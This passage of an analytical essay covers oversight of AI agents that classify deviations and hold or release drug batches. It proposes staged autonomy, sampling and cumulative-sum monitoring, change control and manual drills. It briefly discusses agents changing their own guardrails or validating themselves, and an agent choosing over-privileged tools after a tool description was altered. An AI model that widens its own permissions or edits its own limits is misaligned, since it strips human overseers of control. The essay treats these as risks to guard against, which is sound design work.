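The risk of shortages also limits what an agent should decide alone. If pharmacies and wholesalers have three weeks' stock, patients won't notice a two-week hold, but a five-week hold leaves them without tablets for two weeks. Scattered holds at one plant rarely last that long. A faulty software update is more dangerous, because it could make the same agent hold every batch at 20 plants on one morning. The plant could set up an alarm that calls a senior person when the number of simultaneous holds reaches a limit. The alarm should not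 release the batches automatically, because the agent might have found a real fault that affects all of them.

European companies will soon have another reason to count needless holds, because the new EU medicines legislation includes duties on security of supply. Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says these duties apply earlier than most of the reform.

For some products, the damage from a hold can't be undone. Stassen names personalised medicines among the products that strain traditional oversight. If a treatment made from a patient's own cells keeps for only a few days, a weekend hold may destroy it, and the patient may be too ill for a second attempt. An agent at a plant making such treatments should call a person at once instead of placing the batch on hold and waiting.

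A person should approve the rejection of a batch as well as its release. Unlike a hold, a rejection normally leads to the batch's destruction, which cannot be reversed.

### What regulators and industry would reserve

Regulators have not published a list like the one in the table. The Purolea letter's demand applies to any output, and the PIC/S draft excludes generative AI, but neither distinguishes holding a batch from releasing it. A language model that placed batches on hold could therefore fall under the draft's exclusion, just as one that released them would.

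In March 2026, IFPMA, the global federation of research-based drug companies, published its position in *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, which also does not list any decisions reserved for people. IFPMA calls the draft annex prescriptive and restrictive, and would use the international guideline on quality risk management to decide how much control each use needs.

Its examples are more cautious than that suggests. In its discussion of generative AI, the system drafts reports and summaries for trained people, who are described as the human in the loop. It warns that automation bias may erode oversight, and recommends that companies train and qualify reviewers and make responsibility an explicit part of their role. It also mentions a future in which models update themselves under a plan with performance criteria fixed beforehand. Such a model could change its own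 behaviour but not the criteria for judging it, which fits the distinction drawn above.

IFPMA calls manufacturing a "safe space" for AI, partly because factory data are less personal and ethically sensitive than patients' records. This is a good argument about privacy but a weak one about product safety, because an error in a batch record can still injure thousands of patients. IFPMA has better reasons in existing GMP controls and rigorous risk management, but these protect patients only if they work for the decision in question.

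IFPMA's most useful point is that regulators may hold digital systems to a higher standard than people because the systems are less familiar, so companies need to measure how well people perform. ISPE likewise wanted models to do at least as well as the process they replace, but noted that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible. It also asked regulators to leave room for models that validate themselves, with thought given to where people should intervene. Self-validation would need strict limits, because a model that assesses its own fitness for use comes close to setting its own acceptance criteria.

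Both organisations represent companies or professionals who would benefit from looser rules. Independent writers tend to reserve more decisions for people. Stassen recommends using AI to spot anomalies and trends while the Qualified Person decides. PharmTech (2025) published "Certification by Design", a framework for batch release in highly automated plants, under which Qualified Persons still ensure that release is sound. Drapeau, who is less concerned with a fixed list, would let companies move quickly where a failure has limited consequences and demand more evidence as an agent's authority grows.

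### Are some decisions beyond any safeguard?

Before its June 2026 workshop, the European Medicines Agency asked experts whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient" (*Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*). This question goes further than asking which decisions need a human approver, because it raises the possibility that generative AI should be kept out of some decisions even when a person approves them.

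AI agents should almost never make quality decisions with literally no human approval. A company could have an expert read the original records and decide each case before seeing the agent's answer. The agent could then do little harm, but it would save little work.

EMA next asks whether the effort of building guardrails could become disproportionate or impractical, so that companies should not use generative AI for certain functions. That effort seems the better basis for deciding where to use an agent. Suppose a chemist needs three hours to decide whether a laboratory mistake explains a failed test. To check an agent's conclusion properly, the chemist has to read the same notebook, examine the same instrument log and question the same analyst. This also takes about three hours, so the agent saves no time and adds a source of error. Checking an agent's decision about where a record should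 go takes seconds, so an agent can be worth using for that task even if it makes more mistakes.

On the same page, EMA also refers to high-risk areas where deficiencies are hard to detect and could seriously affect patients. Decisions about specifications, invalidated test results and batch release all fit that description, and checking them thoroughly takes nearly as much effort as doing the work. An agent may still help with parts of them, for example by finding records for a person to read.

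Changes to the agent's own limits come closest to a true exception. A guardrail doesn't protect against an agent that is allowed to remove it. The plant could add a second guardrail to protect the first, but it would have to prevent the agent from changing the second, so it would still be withholding that power. An agent may suggest that its limits are too tight, but it should not be able to change them.

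Official answers are still to come. The annex is expected in early 2027, according to minutes of a June meeting by EMA (2026), later than the end-of-year date the agency announced in February. The EMA draft agenda includes a presentation by an EFPIA speaker on the limits of risk-based controls.

### If the agent is better than people

The strongest objection to reserving decisions is that it may cost lives. Suppose good tests show that an agent misses 1% of critical deviations, while the present human process misses 3%. Reviewers who approve the agent's classifications catch 40% of its misses, but they also wrongly lower the class of 2% of the deviations that it got right. In 100 plants with 30 critical deviations each, a year would look like this (all figures invented):

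| Who decides | Share missed | Critical deviations missed, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People, as today | 3% | 90 |
| Agent alone | 1% | 30 |
| Agent, with a reviewer who may change any class | 2.58% | 77 |
| Agent, with a reviewer who may only raise a class | 0.6% | 18 |

Requiring ordinary human approval would cause 47 more misses a year than letting the agent act alone. Anyone who defends that requirement on safety grounds has to explain why patients should bear the risk from those extra misses.

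Part of the answer is that the asymmetry between holding and releasing, in the last row, can apply to people as well as machines. A reviewer who can make the outcome more cautious, but can't make it less cautious alone, adds protection even when the agent is better. This also causes delays and more false alarms, which can hurt patients too when a medicine is scarce. Limiting reviewers in this way answers the objection for missed hazards in classification, but it doesn't help with a recall, where neither choice is clearly the cautious one.

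The objection also depends on someone having measured the error rates of both the agent and the staff. Drapeau says that most organisations have never measured how often their people make mistakes. For now, a company that claims its agent outperforms its staff will usually not know the staff's error rate. But companies can start measuring it, so defenders of human approval need better arguments than missing data.

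A kind of accident that makes up one in 1,000 critical deviations has only about a 34% chance of appearing in a test with 421 cases (1 − 0.999^421). Suppose the agent always misses it, while people catch it nine times in ten. The agent still misses fewer critical deviations in total, about 11 per 1,000 against 30 for people. But if each rare accident does as much harm as 100 ordinary ones, the agent's misses do as much harm as about 110 ordinary accidents, and people's as much as about 40. The agent does more harm than people once a rare accident is more than about 22 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

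This argument justifies sending unfamiliar events to a person for approval, but not the hundredth dryer fault. It requires that a program can recognise unfamiliar events by a new machine, supplier or material. It also depends on people being good at handling rare accidents, which nobody has measured either. A person may have an advantage because they can walk to the machine and ask what happened, but they may never have seen such an accident before.

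Correlated errors across sites are a stronger concern. Suppose 20 plants buy powder from one supplier, and a contaminated delivery causes a small deviation at each. If investigators at each plant independently miss its importance 10% of the time, two plants miss it on average, but the others can warn them. If all 20 plants instead use an agent that misses 5% of such events and gives every plant the same answer, the average falls to one. But in one case out of 20, every plant misses the contamination and nobody raises the alarm.

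Human approval at every plant is a poor remedy for this. At the packaging site described in Pharmaceutical Online, people approved every classification, yet the tool underrated deviations across the whole site. Having different decision-makers at different plants works better. If two of the 20 plants left this task to people whose errors were independent of the agent's, the chance that everyone missed the contamination would fall from one in 20 to one in 2,000 (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1). Real investigators share training and habits, so the gain would be smaller. This supports keeping some human decision-makers, or a different agent, somewhere in the industry and comparing results between sites, rather than requiring a human signature on every record.

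The remaining argument for human approval is responsibility, because patients and inspectors need someone who can explain a decision and bear its consequences. Drapeau points out that FDA sent its warning letter to the manufacturer, not the agent. But a quality manager can take responsibility for an agent by approving its use, limits and monitoring, much as the quality unit answers for a cleaning procedure without approving every cleaning. If the law requires a signature on each classification and the signatory has no realistic way to find the errors, the signature gives the company someone to blame but does little for patients.

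Responsibility is a stronger reason for human approval when accurate predictions can't settle the decision. For example, a batch of tablets might dissolve slightly too slowly when no other supplier has stock and 33,000 people depend on the medicine. An excellent agent might predict how many people would suffer from weaker tablets and how many from having none. Someone still has to decide how to weigh a small risk to everybody against a serious risk to a few, and whether regulators and doctors should have a say before the batch ships.

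A company could set such weights in advance and have the agent apply them. That would be reasonable for common cases, since people would have made the choice when they set the weights. But a person would still have to decide what to do in a shortage that nobody foresaw, because no weights would exist for it.

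## How would permission be extended, monitored and withdrawn?

If regulators one day allow an agent to classify ordinary deviations without a person approving each one, the invented plant could extend the agent's authority in four stages and reduce it when something goes wrong.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Entry criterion | Who signs | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow operation | Classify live cases, with no effect | It passes the tests on old records, searches and faults | A process expert for the criteria, the quality unit for the plan | Any attempt to act outside its envelope (back to development) |
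| 2. Approval of every output | Propose a class, which waits for a person | A year in shadow with at most one miss in 30 critical deviations and false alarms within 2 points of the staff's. Reviewers catch at least 19 of 24 planted errors | Head of the quality unit | A critical deviation gets past both agent and reviewer, or reviewers catch too few planted errors |
| 3. Exceptions plus a random sample | Classify alone, unless software flags the case or draws it for the sample | Evidence equivalent to 99 critical cases without a miss, and rules that allow it | Head of the quality unit, after consulting the Qualified Person | Too many errors in the sample, or a critical deviation that takes effect as "minor" |
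| 4. Autonomous action in a fixed envelope | Classify alone. People handle flagged cases and read the sample afterwards | About a year of sampled decisions with an error rate near 1%, and staff who can still do the work by hand | Head of the quality unit and the site's senior management | As for stage 3, or an untested change, or a failed manual drill |

The stages and their numerical criteria are a proposal, but some of the parts have precedents. Companies run real-time release testing in parallel with the laboratory test, and operators at Yokkaichi approved the AI controller's settings for six months before it moved the valves itself. The European draft annex on AI makes a process expert responsible for acceptance criteria. Burugupalli and colleagues want quality and governance staff to approve the remaining risk and the rules for revalidation.

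PIC/S's draft revision of *Annex 11*, the guideline on computerised systems, comes closest to a provisional permission. It would allow a company to start using a system that has missed some acceptance criteria if a documented assessment shows that the shortcomings won't affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. The plant could use this clause to justify stage 2, but only if it has measured how many of the agent's errors its reviewers catch.

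The agent gains the most authority at stage 3. If software flags 225 of the 1,500 deviations a year and a person reads 300 of the other 1,275, 975 classifications take effect unread. Stage 4 changes less, mainly because sampled records no longer wait to be read. The plant should therefore require the strongest evidence before stage 3. The entry test for stage 2 can be weaker because a reviewer still reads everything at that stage. The test allows at most one miss in 30 critical deviations, so an agent that misses 5% of them would pass about 55% of the time, and one that misses 10% would pass 18% of the time.

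Ten plants that pooled their cases would need about 186 to match 99 independent ones, if results within each plant are as alike as in the earlier example. They would collect 186 in seven or eight months. An agent that misses only 1% of cases would still have a 37% chance of getting 99 independent cases right in a row, and many good agents would therefore stay at stage 2.

Each of the agent's tasks can be at a different stage. Routing might reach stage 4 within a year, while classification stays at stage 2. But under the positions regulators have published so far, no task could go beyond stage 2 in the United States, because FDA's drug centre wants a person to clear every output. If the final European annex keeps its exclusion of language models, the plant could not take any critical task beyond shadow operation in Europe.

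The agent should be unable to skip a stage. Burugupalli and colleagues rate an agent's risk by the actions it could reach if a control failed, as well as those its workflow permits. By that standard, an agent whose account can change records isn't really in shadow operation, even if it has been told not to change them, so at stage 1 it needs a read-only account.

Withdrawing permission should be much easier than extending it. Any investigator at the plant could suspend the agent immediately, but only the head of the quality unit could restart it.

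### Why flagged cases are not enough

At stage 3, people could save more time by reading only the flagged cases, but they could miss a rise in errors among the rest. ISPE's preferred arrangement, in which automated monitoring alerts experts when a threshold is crossed, comes close to this. Suppose that in a year the agent gets 30 of the 225 flagged deviations wrong and 13 of the 1,275 others, or about 1%. The plant then introduces a new report form, and errors among the unflagged cases rise to 38, or about 3%. Reviewers who read only flagged cases still find 30 errors a year, although the number of uncorrected errors has almost tripled.

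A better threshold would flag some of the agent's confident errors, but the plant couldn't tell how many remained unless someone read unflagged cases. An ordinary program should therefore draw 25 unflagged cases at random each month, and a person should classify each one from the original record before seeing the agent's answer.

The first 100 sampled decisions will give only weak evidence of whether the true error rate is 1% or 3%. At least one error is likely in either case, with a probability of 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% at 1% and 1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95% at 3%. Finding exactly one error favours the lower rate, since this happens 37% of the time at 1% and only 15% of the time at 3%.

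### Adding up the evidence

A cumulative-sum chart combines the results of successive reviews into one score. An error is three times as likely at a 3% error rate as at 1%, so it adds ln(0.03/0.01) ≈ 1.099 to the score. A correct decision is slightly less likely at 3%, so it adds ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ −0.0204. Dividing both by 0.0204 and rounding makes each error add 54 points and each correct decision subtract 1. The score never falls below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline. Suppose the plant sets the alarm at 100 points.

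| Decisions reviewed | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | All correct | 0 |
| 41 | Wrong | 54 |
| 42–71 | All correct | 24 |
| 72 | Wrong | 78 |
| 73–92 | All correct | 58 |
| 93 | Wrong | 112, which sets off the alarm |

None of these errors alone would have set off the alarm. If the agent had made 54 correct decisions after the first error, the score would have returned to zero.

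An agent whose true error rate stays at 1% sets off this alarm by chance once in about 780 reviews, or every two and a half years at 25 a month. At 3%, the alarm takes about 113 reviews on average, or four and a half months. In that time the agent makes about 14 unflagged errors, compared with the five expected at 1%. Treating every error as an alarm would cut the average delay to about six weeks, but an agent at 1% would then cause a false alarm every four months.

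A sequential test is better than a chart for deciding whether to enter stage 4, because it ends by choosing between the two error rates. It uses the same points as the chart but lets the score go below zero. The plant concludes that the rate is 3% if the score reaches +145 and 1% if it reaches −145, with roughly a 5% chance of error in each case. At 25 reviews a month, the test takes about a year on average if the rate is 1% and eight months if it is 3%. A test with a fixed number of reviews would need about 500, or 20 months.

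Neither method can monitor the most dangerous error. If the agent misses 1.5 critical deviations a year, all of them unflagged, the sample will contain one about every three years, or about every year and a half if the miss rate doubled. The plant therefore has to keep testing the agent on critical cases inserted into a test copy of the system, and to share the agent's live misses with other plants that use it.

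### Monitoring drift, sites and late results

Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, advises more extensive monitoring for highly autonomous AI systems. At stage 2, the invented plant's reviewers see every case and may notice that something has changed. At stage 3 they see only about a third of cases, so the plant needs more extensive monitoring.

Under clause 10.3 of the draft annex on AI, a company should regularly monitor a model's performance to detect changes in the computerised system. PIC/S gives the example of a change in lighting, which could affect a camera that inspects vials. The deviation agent's performance might decline similarly if the index behind its search tool stopped updating. Under clause 10.4, the company should also regularly check that the inputs are still within the range the model was meant for, and define measures of any drift.

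AI Act Conformity's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to meeting the EU's AI Act, distinguishes several ways a model's surroundings can change. In a covariate shift, the inputs differ from the training data, as when a new packaging line produces many reports of a kind the agent has rarely seen. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, if the plant lowers the dryer's temperature limit, a report worded the same as last year's may now describe a major deviation.

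Packaging accounts for about 25 of the plant's 125 deviations in an average month, and by chance the number would usually fall between 16 and 34. A month with 40 should be investigated, though the agent may be classifying all 40 correctly. Concept drift can also raise the error rate without changing any input measure. ISPE proposed merging clauses 10.3 and 10.4, with input monitoring only "where appropriate", but a deviation agent needs monitoring of both inputs and errors because each can miss what the other detects. ISPE's suggestion that companies plan for drift before testing begins is more useful, because the plant can then decide which input changes would trigger a retest before it has a stake in the result.

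The plant also needs error rates for each site and product, because a pattern like the one at the packaging site described in Pharmaceutical Online doesn't show in single cases. A periodic review revealed that pattern, and the revision of Annex 11 would emphasise such reviews. *Draft Annex 11 Section 14*, a practitioner's commentary, quotes the draft as requiring companies to verify that systems "remain fit for intended use and in a validated state".

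Errors are harder to detect in small groups. If the 300 decisions sampled over a year cover five product lines equally, each line gets 60. At a 3% error rate, the chance of finding at least one error among those 60 is about 84%. The plant could read more cases from a new product for its first few months, but it would then have to weight the results when calculating the overall error rate.

Burugupalli and colleagues recommend logging overrides, edits, rejected recommendations and escalations. A fall in overrides is hard to interpret without planted errors, and changes in escalations can be ambiguous too. A rise in escalations may mean that the agent is meeting unfamiliar cases and escalating them as intended. A sudden fall is more worrying. If the agent normally escalates 19 cases a month but only five in the month after an update, someone has probably changed the escalation threshold or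 the way the model reports its confidence.

Some errors come to light much later. A patient may complain about a tablet 14 months after the agent misclassified a deviation in its batch, by which time the plant may have replaced the agent's model twice. The plant should count the error against the version that made it. It should also compare versions after the same length of time, because a version that has run for two months will usually have fewer complaints than one that has run for two years, even if it is worse.

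### What to retest after a change

Clause 10.1 requires the company to put the tested model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before use. The company must document every later change, evaluate whether the model needs retesting and fully justify any decision not to retest. ISPE wanted to cut this detail and keep only the basic requirement. But the detail matters for an agent because a small change can alter its behaviour. For example, an irrelevant note in the tool descriptions made DeepSeek choose over-privileged tools more often.

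Burugupalli and colleagues list material changes to models, prompts, tools, data sources, permissions and intended use as triggers for revalidation. They do not say how much testing each change needs at a medicines plant. The following is a proposal:

| Change | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | Everything, against the original human baseline, followed by shadow operation |
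| Prompt | Someone adds an instruction to keep reports short | All the standard old cases, compared one by one, and the tests of when the agent stops |
| Tool | A new search index | Whether it finds the decisive records, what happens when it fails, and complete runs |
| Permission | The agent may now change a closed record | The envelope itself, attempts to exceed it, and the stage at which the agent should operate |
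| Source document | A revised dryer procedure | Cases the document governs, and whether the agent uses the new version from the right day |
| Use | A new site or product | Shadow operation there, whatever stage the agent has reached elsewhere |

A plant that revises several procedures a week can't repeat every test each time, but it could run 200 standard cases overnight after any change. If a change caused new errors in 2% of cases, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 98% (1 − 0.98^200). But if the change affected only dryers, and only three of the 200 cases involved dryers, the run might show no errors. The table therefore adds cases that the changed document governs.

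Reference answers can also go out of date when procedures change. Once the plant lowers the dryer's temperature limit, some old cases that were correctly rated "minor" should become "major". If the agent still matches every old answer, it is probably still using the old limit.

Because some changes happen without anyone requesting them, Clause 10.2 requires configuration control, with effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. The plant could run a program every night that computes a digital fingerprint of the prompt, tool descriptions and settings stored on its own servers, and stops the agent if the fingerprint doesn't match the approved one. This doesn't work for a hosted model because, as Drapeau points out, a change that the company can't observe can't trigger its change control. PIC/S's draft Annex 11 would at least have the contract specify how the supplier releases new versions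 and whether the customer can test them first.

The reviewers are part of the tested arrangement. The plant would also have to requalify them before stage 3, because flagged cases would rise from 15% to about 43% of what they read.

### Responding to a failure

In Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (2026), Kayla Britt describes an agent that reviews batch records and reports exceptions to quality assurance staff. The agent checks a result against the process limit in a document that is current and approved, but for the wrong strength of the product. The result is within that limit, so the agent reports nothing, and the staff approve the record.

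Suppose that in March the invented plant finds its deviation agent making the same kind of mistake. The plant first stops the agent by withdrawing its permission to change records, putting unfinished cases on hold and returning the work to people. It also preserves the logs and the exact configuration, because restarting or updating the agent could destroy the evidence. The failure is itself a deviation, and a person should classify it.

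Next, staff find every affected decision, because the error that started the investigation involved only one batch. The logs show that the agent first opened the wrong document in October, after an update. Since then it has classified about 625 deviations and used the document in 40 of them. They reclassify all 40 from the original records and change the class of nine. Those nine concern six batches, four of which have already shipped. The other two stay in quarantine, and the quality unit and the Qualified Person assess whether the four shipped batches need a recall.

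Staff then have to locate the faulty step. Britt argues that recording "the agent missed the excursion" describes what happened but not why, or where to correct it. The plant could replace one part of the run at a time. If the agent classifies the case correctly in ten out of ten runs when someone gives it the right document, the fault is probably in how it finds documents. The search tool might be ranking them badly, or someone might have filed the document under the wrong strength in October. Adding a prompt instruction to check the strength might help in either case, but it would leave a misfiled document in place for the next program that uses it.

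Britt distinguishes such locatable defects from the variation that remains in a probabilistic system after a company has ruled them out. To tell them apart, she would first establish the normal failure rate for each type of failure and input, in the tradition of Walter Shewhart's 1931 control charts. These charts show whether a process is varying within its usual range or something new has disturbed it. The distinction is useful because no single correction will remove ordinary variation, so the plant would have to add a check or narrow the envelope instead.

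It could also give managers an excuse to close cases too early. If the plant's usual rate of wrong-document errors is 1%, a manager could attribute the next one to normal variation and look no further. Britt herself warns that faults in inherited data can look like chance. If the wrong filing was already there when the plant measured its normal failure rate, its effects are included in that rate and won't show up on the chart. So staff should try to find the cause of any missed critical deviation, even if the overall rate looks normal.

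Under PIC/S's draft Annex 11, companies should investigate the root cause and impact of significant deviations in a computerised system, and verify that the corrective action worked. The plant would correct the filing, add a rule that makes the document tool reject a mismatched strength, and retest the agent on the nine cases and on new ones like them. The agent would then start again in shadow operation. If the correction changed how the agent works, the critical cases it got right before the failure would no longer count towards the 99, even if it had got 80 right in a row.

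### Keeping people able to do the work

Returning the agent to an earlier stage depends on people who can still classify deviations. If the plant's investigators have lost that skill, moving the agent from stage 4 to stage 2 gives it reviewers who can't recognise its mistakes.

The work also has to continue while the agent is stopped. Suppose six deviations arrive each day, and each takes a person two hours to classify, including the search for past cases. That is 12 hours of work a day, or nearly two people's time. If only one investigator can still classify deviations, and spends seven hours a day on them, the backlog grows by two or three a day and reaches 50 after four weeks, while the affected batches wait in quarantine.

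The current EU guideline on computerised systems gives some support for preserving this ability. *New EU GMP Guide Annex 11 "Computerised Systems"*, a news item on the guideline's publication, lists business continuity among its subjects. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) also says that replacing a manual operation with a computerised system should not reduce quality or increase the overall risk of the process. PIC/S's draft revision keeps the condition on risk. An agent that classifies well on ordinary days could still increase the overall risk if the plant can't cope without it. None of these documents specifies how often staff should practise.

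The random sample provides some of the practice. If five investigators share the 25 cases a month and classify them from the original records, each classifies five a month without seeing the agent's answer. They should also sometimes search the old records without the agent's search tool, because they may lose that tool too if the agent is stopped.

A drill would test whether the whole arrangement works. Drapeau describes how makers of sterile medicines test their own arrangements with a media fill, in which operators carry out the real process with a growth medium in place of the product. Companies repeat this test, which covers the people, the equipment and the room together. The invented plant could switch the agent off for a week twice a year, at short notice. Staff would classify about 30 real deviations by hand, and a blinded panel would check the results.

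An average week contains fewer than one critical deviation, so the drill also needs planted ones in a test copy of the system. Investigators who still recognise 90% of critical deviations would have about a 96% chance of finding at least 16 of 20 planted cases, compared with about 5% for investigators whose recognition had fallen to 60%. The plant should compare the result with the baseline it measured before the agent arrived, because a comparison with last year's drill could hide a slow decline. It should also report new employees separately, because someone who joined after stage 3 may never have classified a deviation without the agent and would first need to learn the work.
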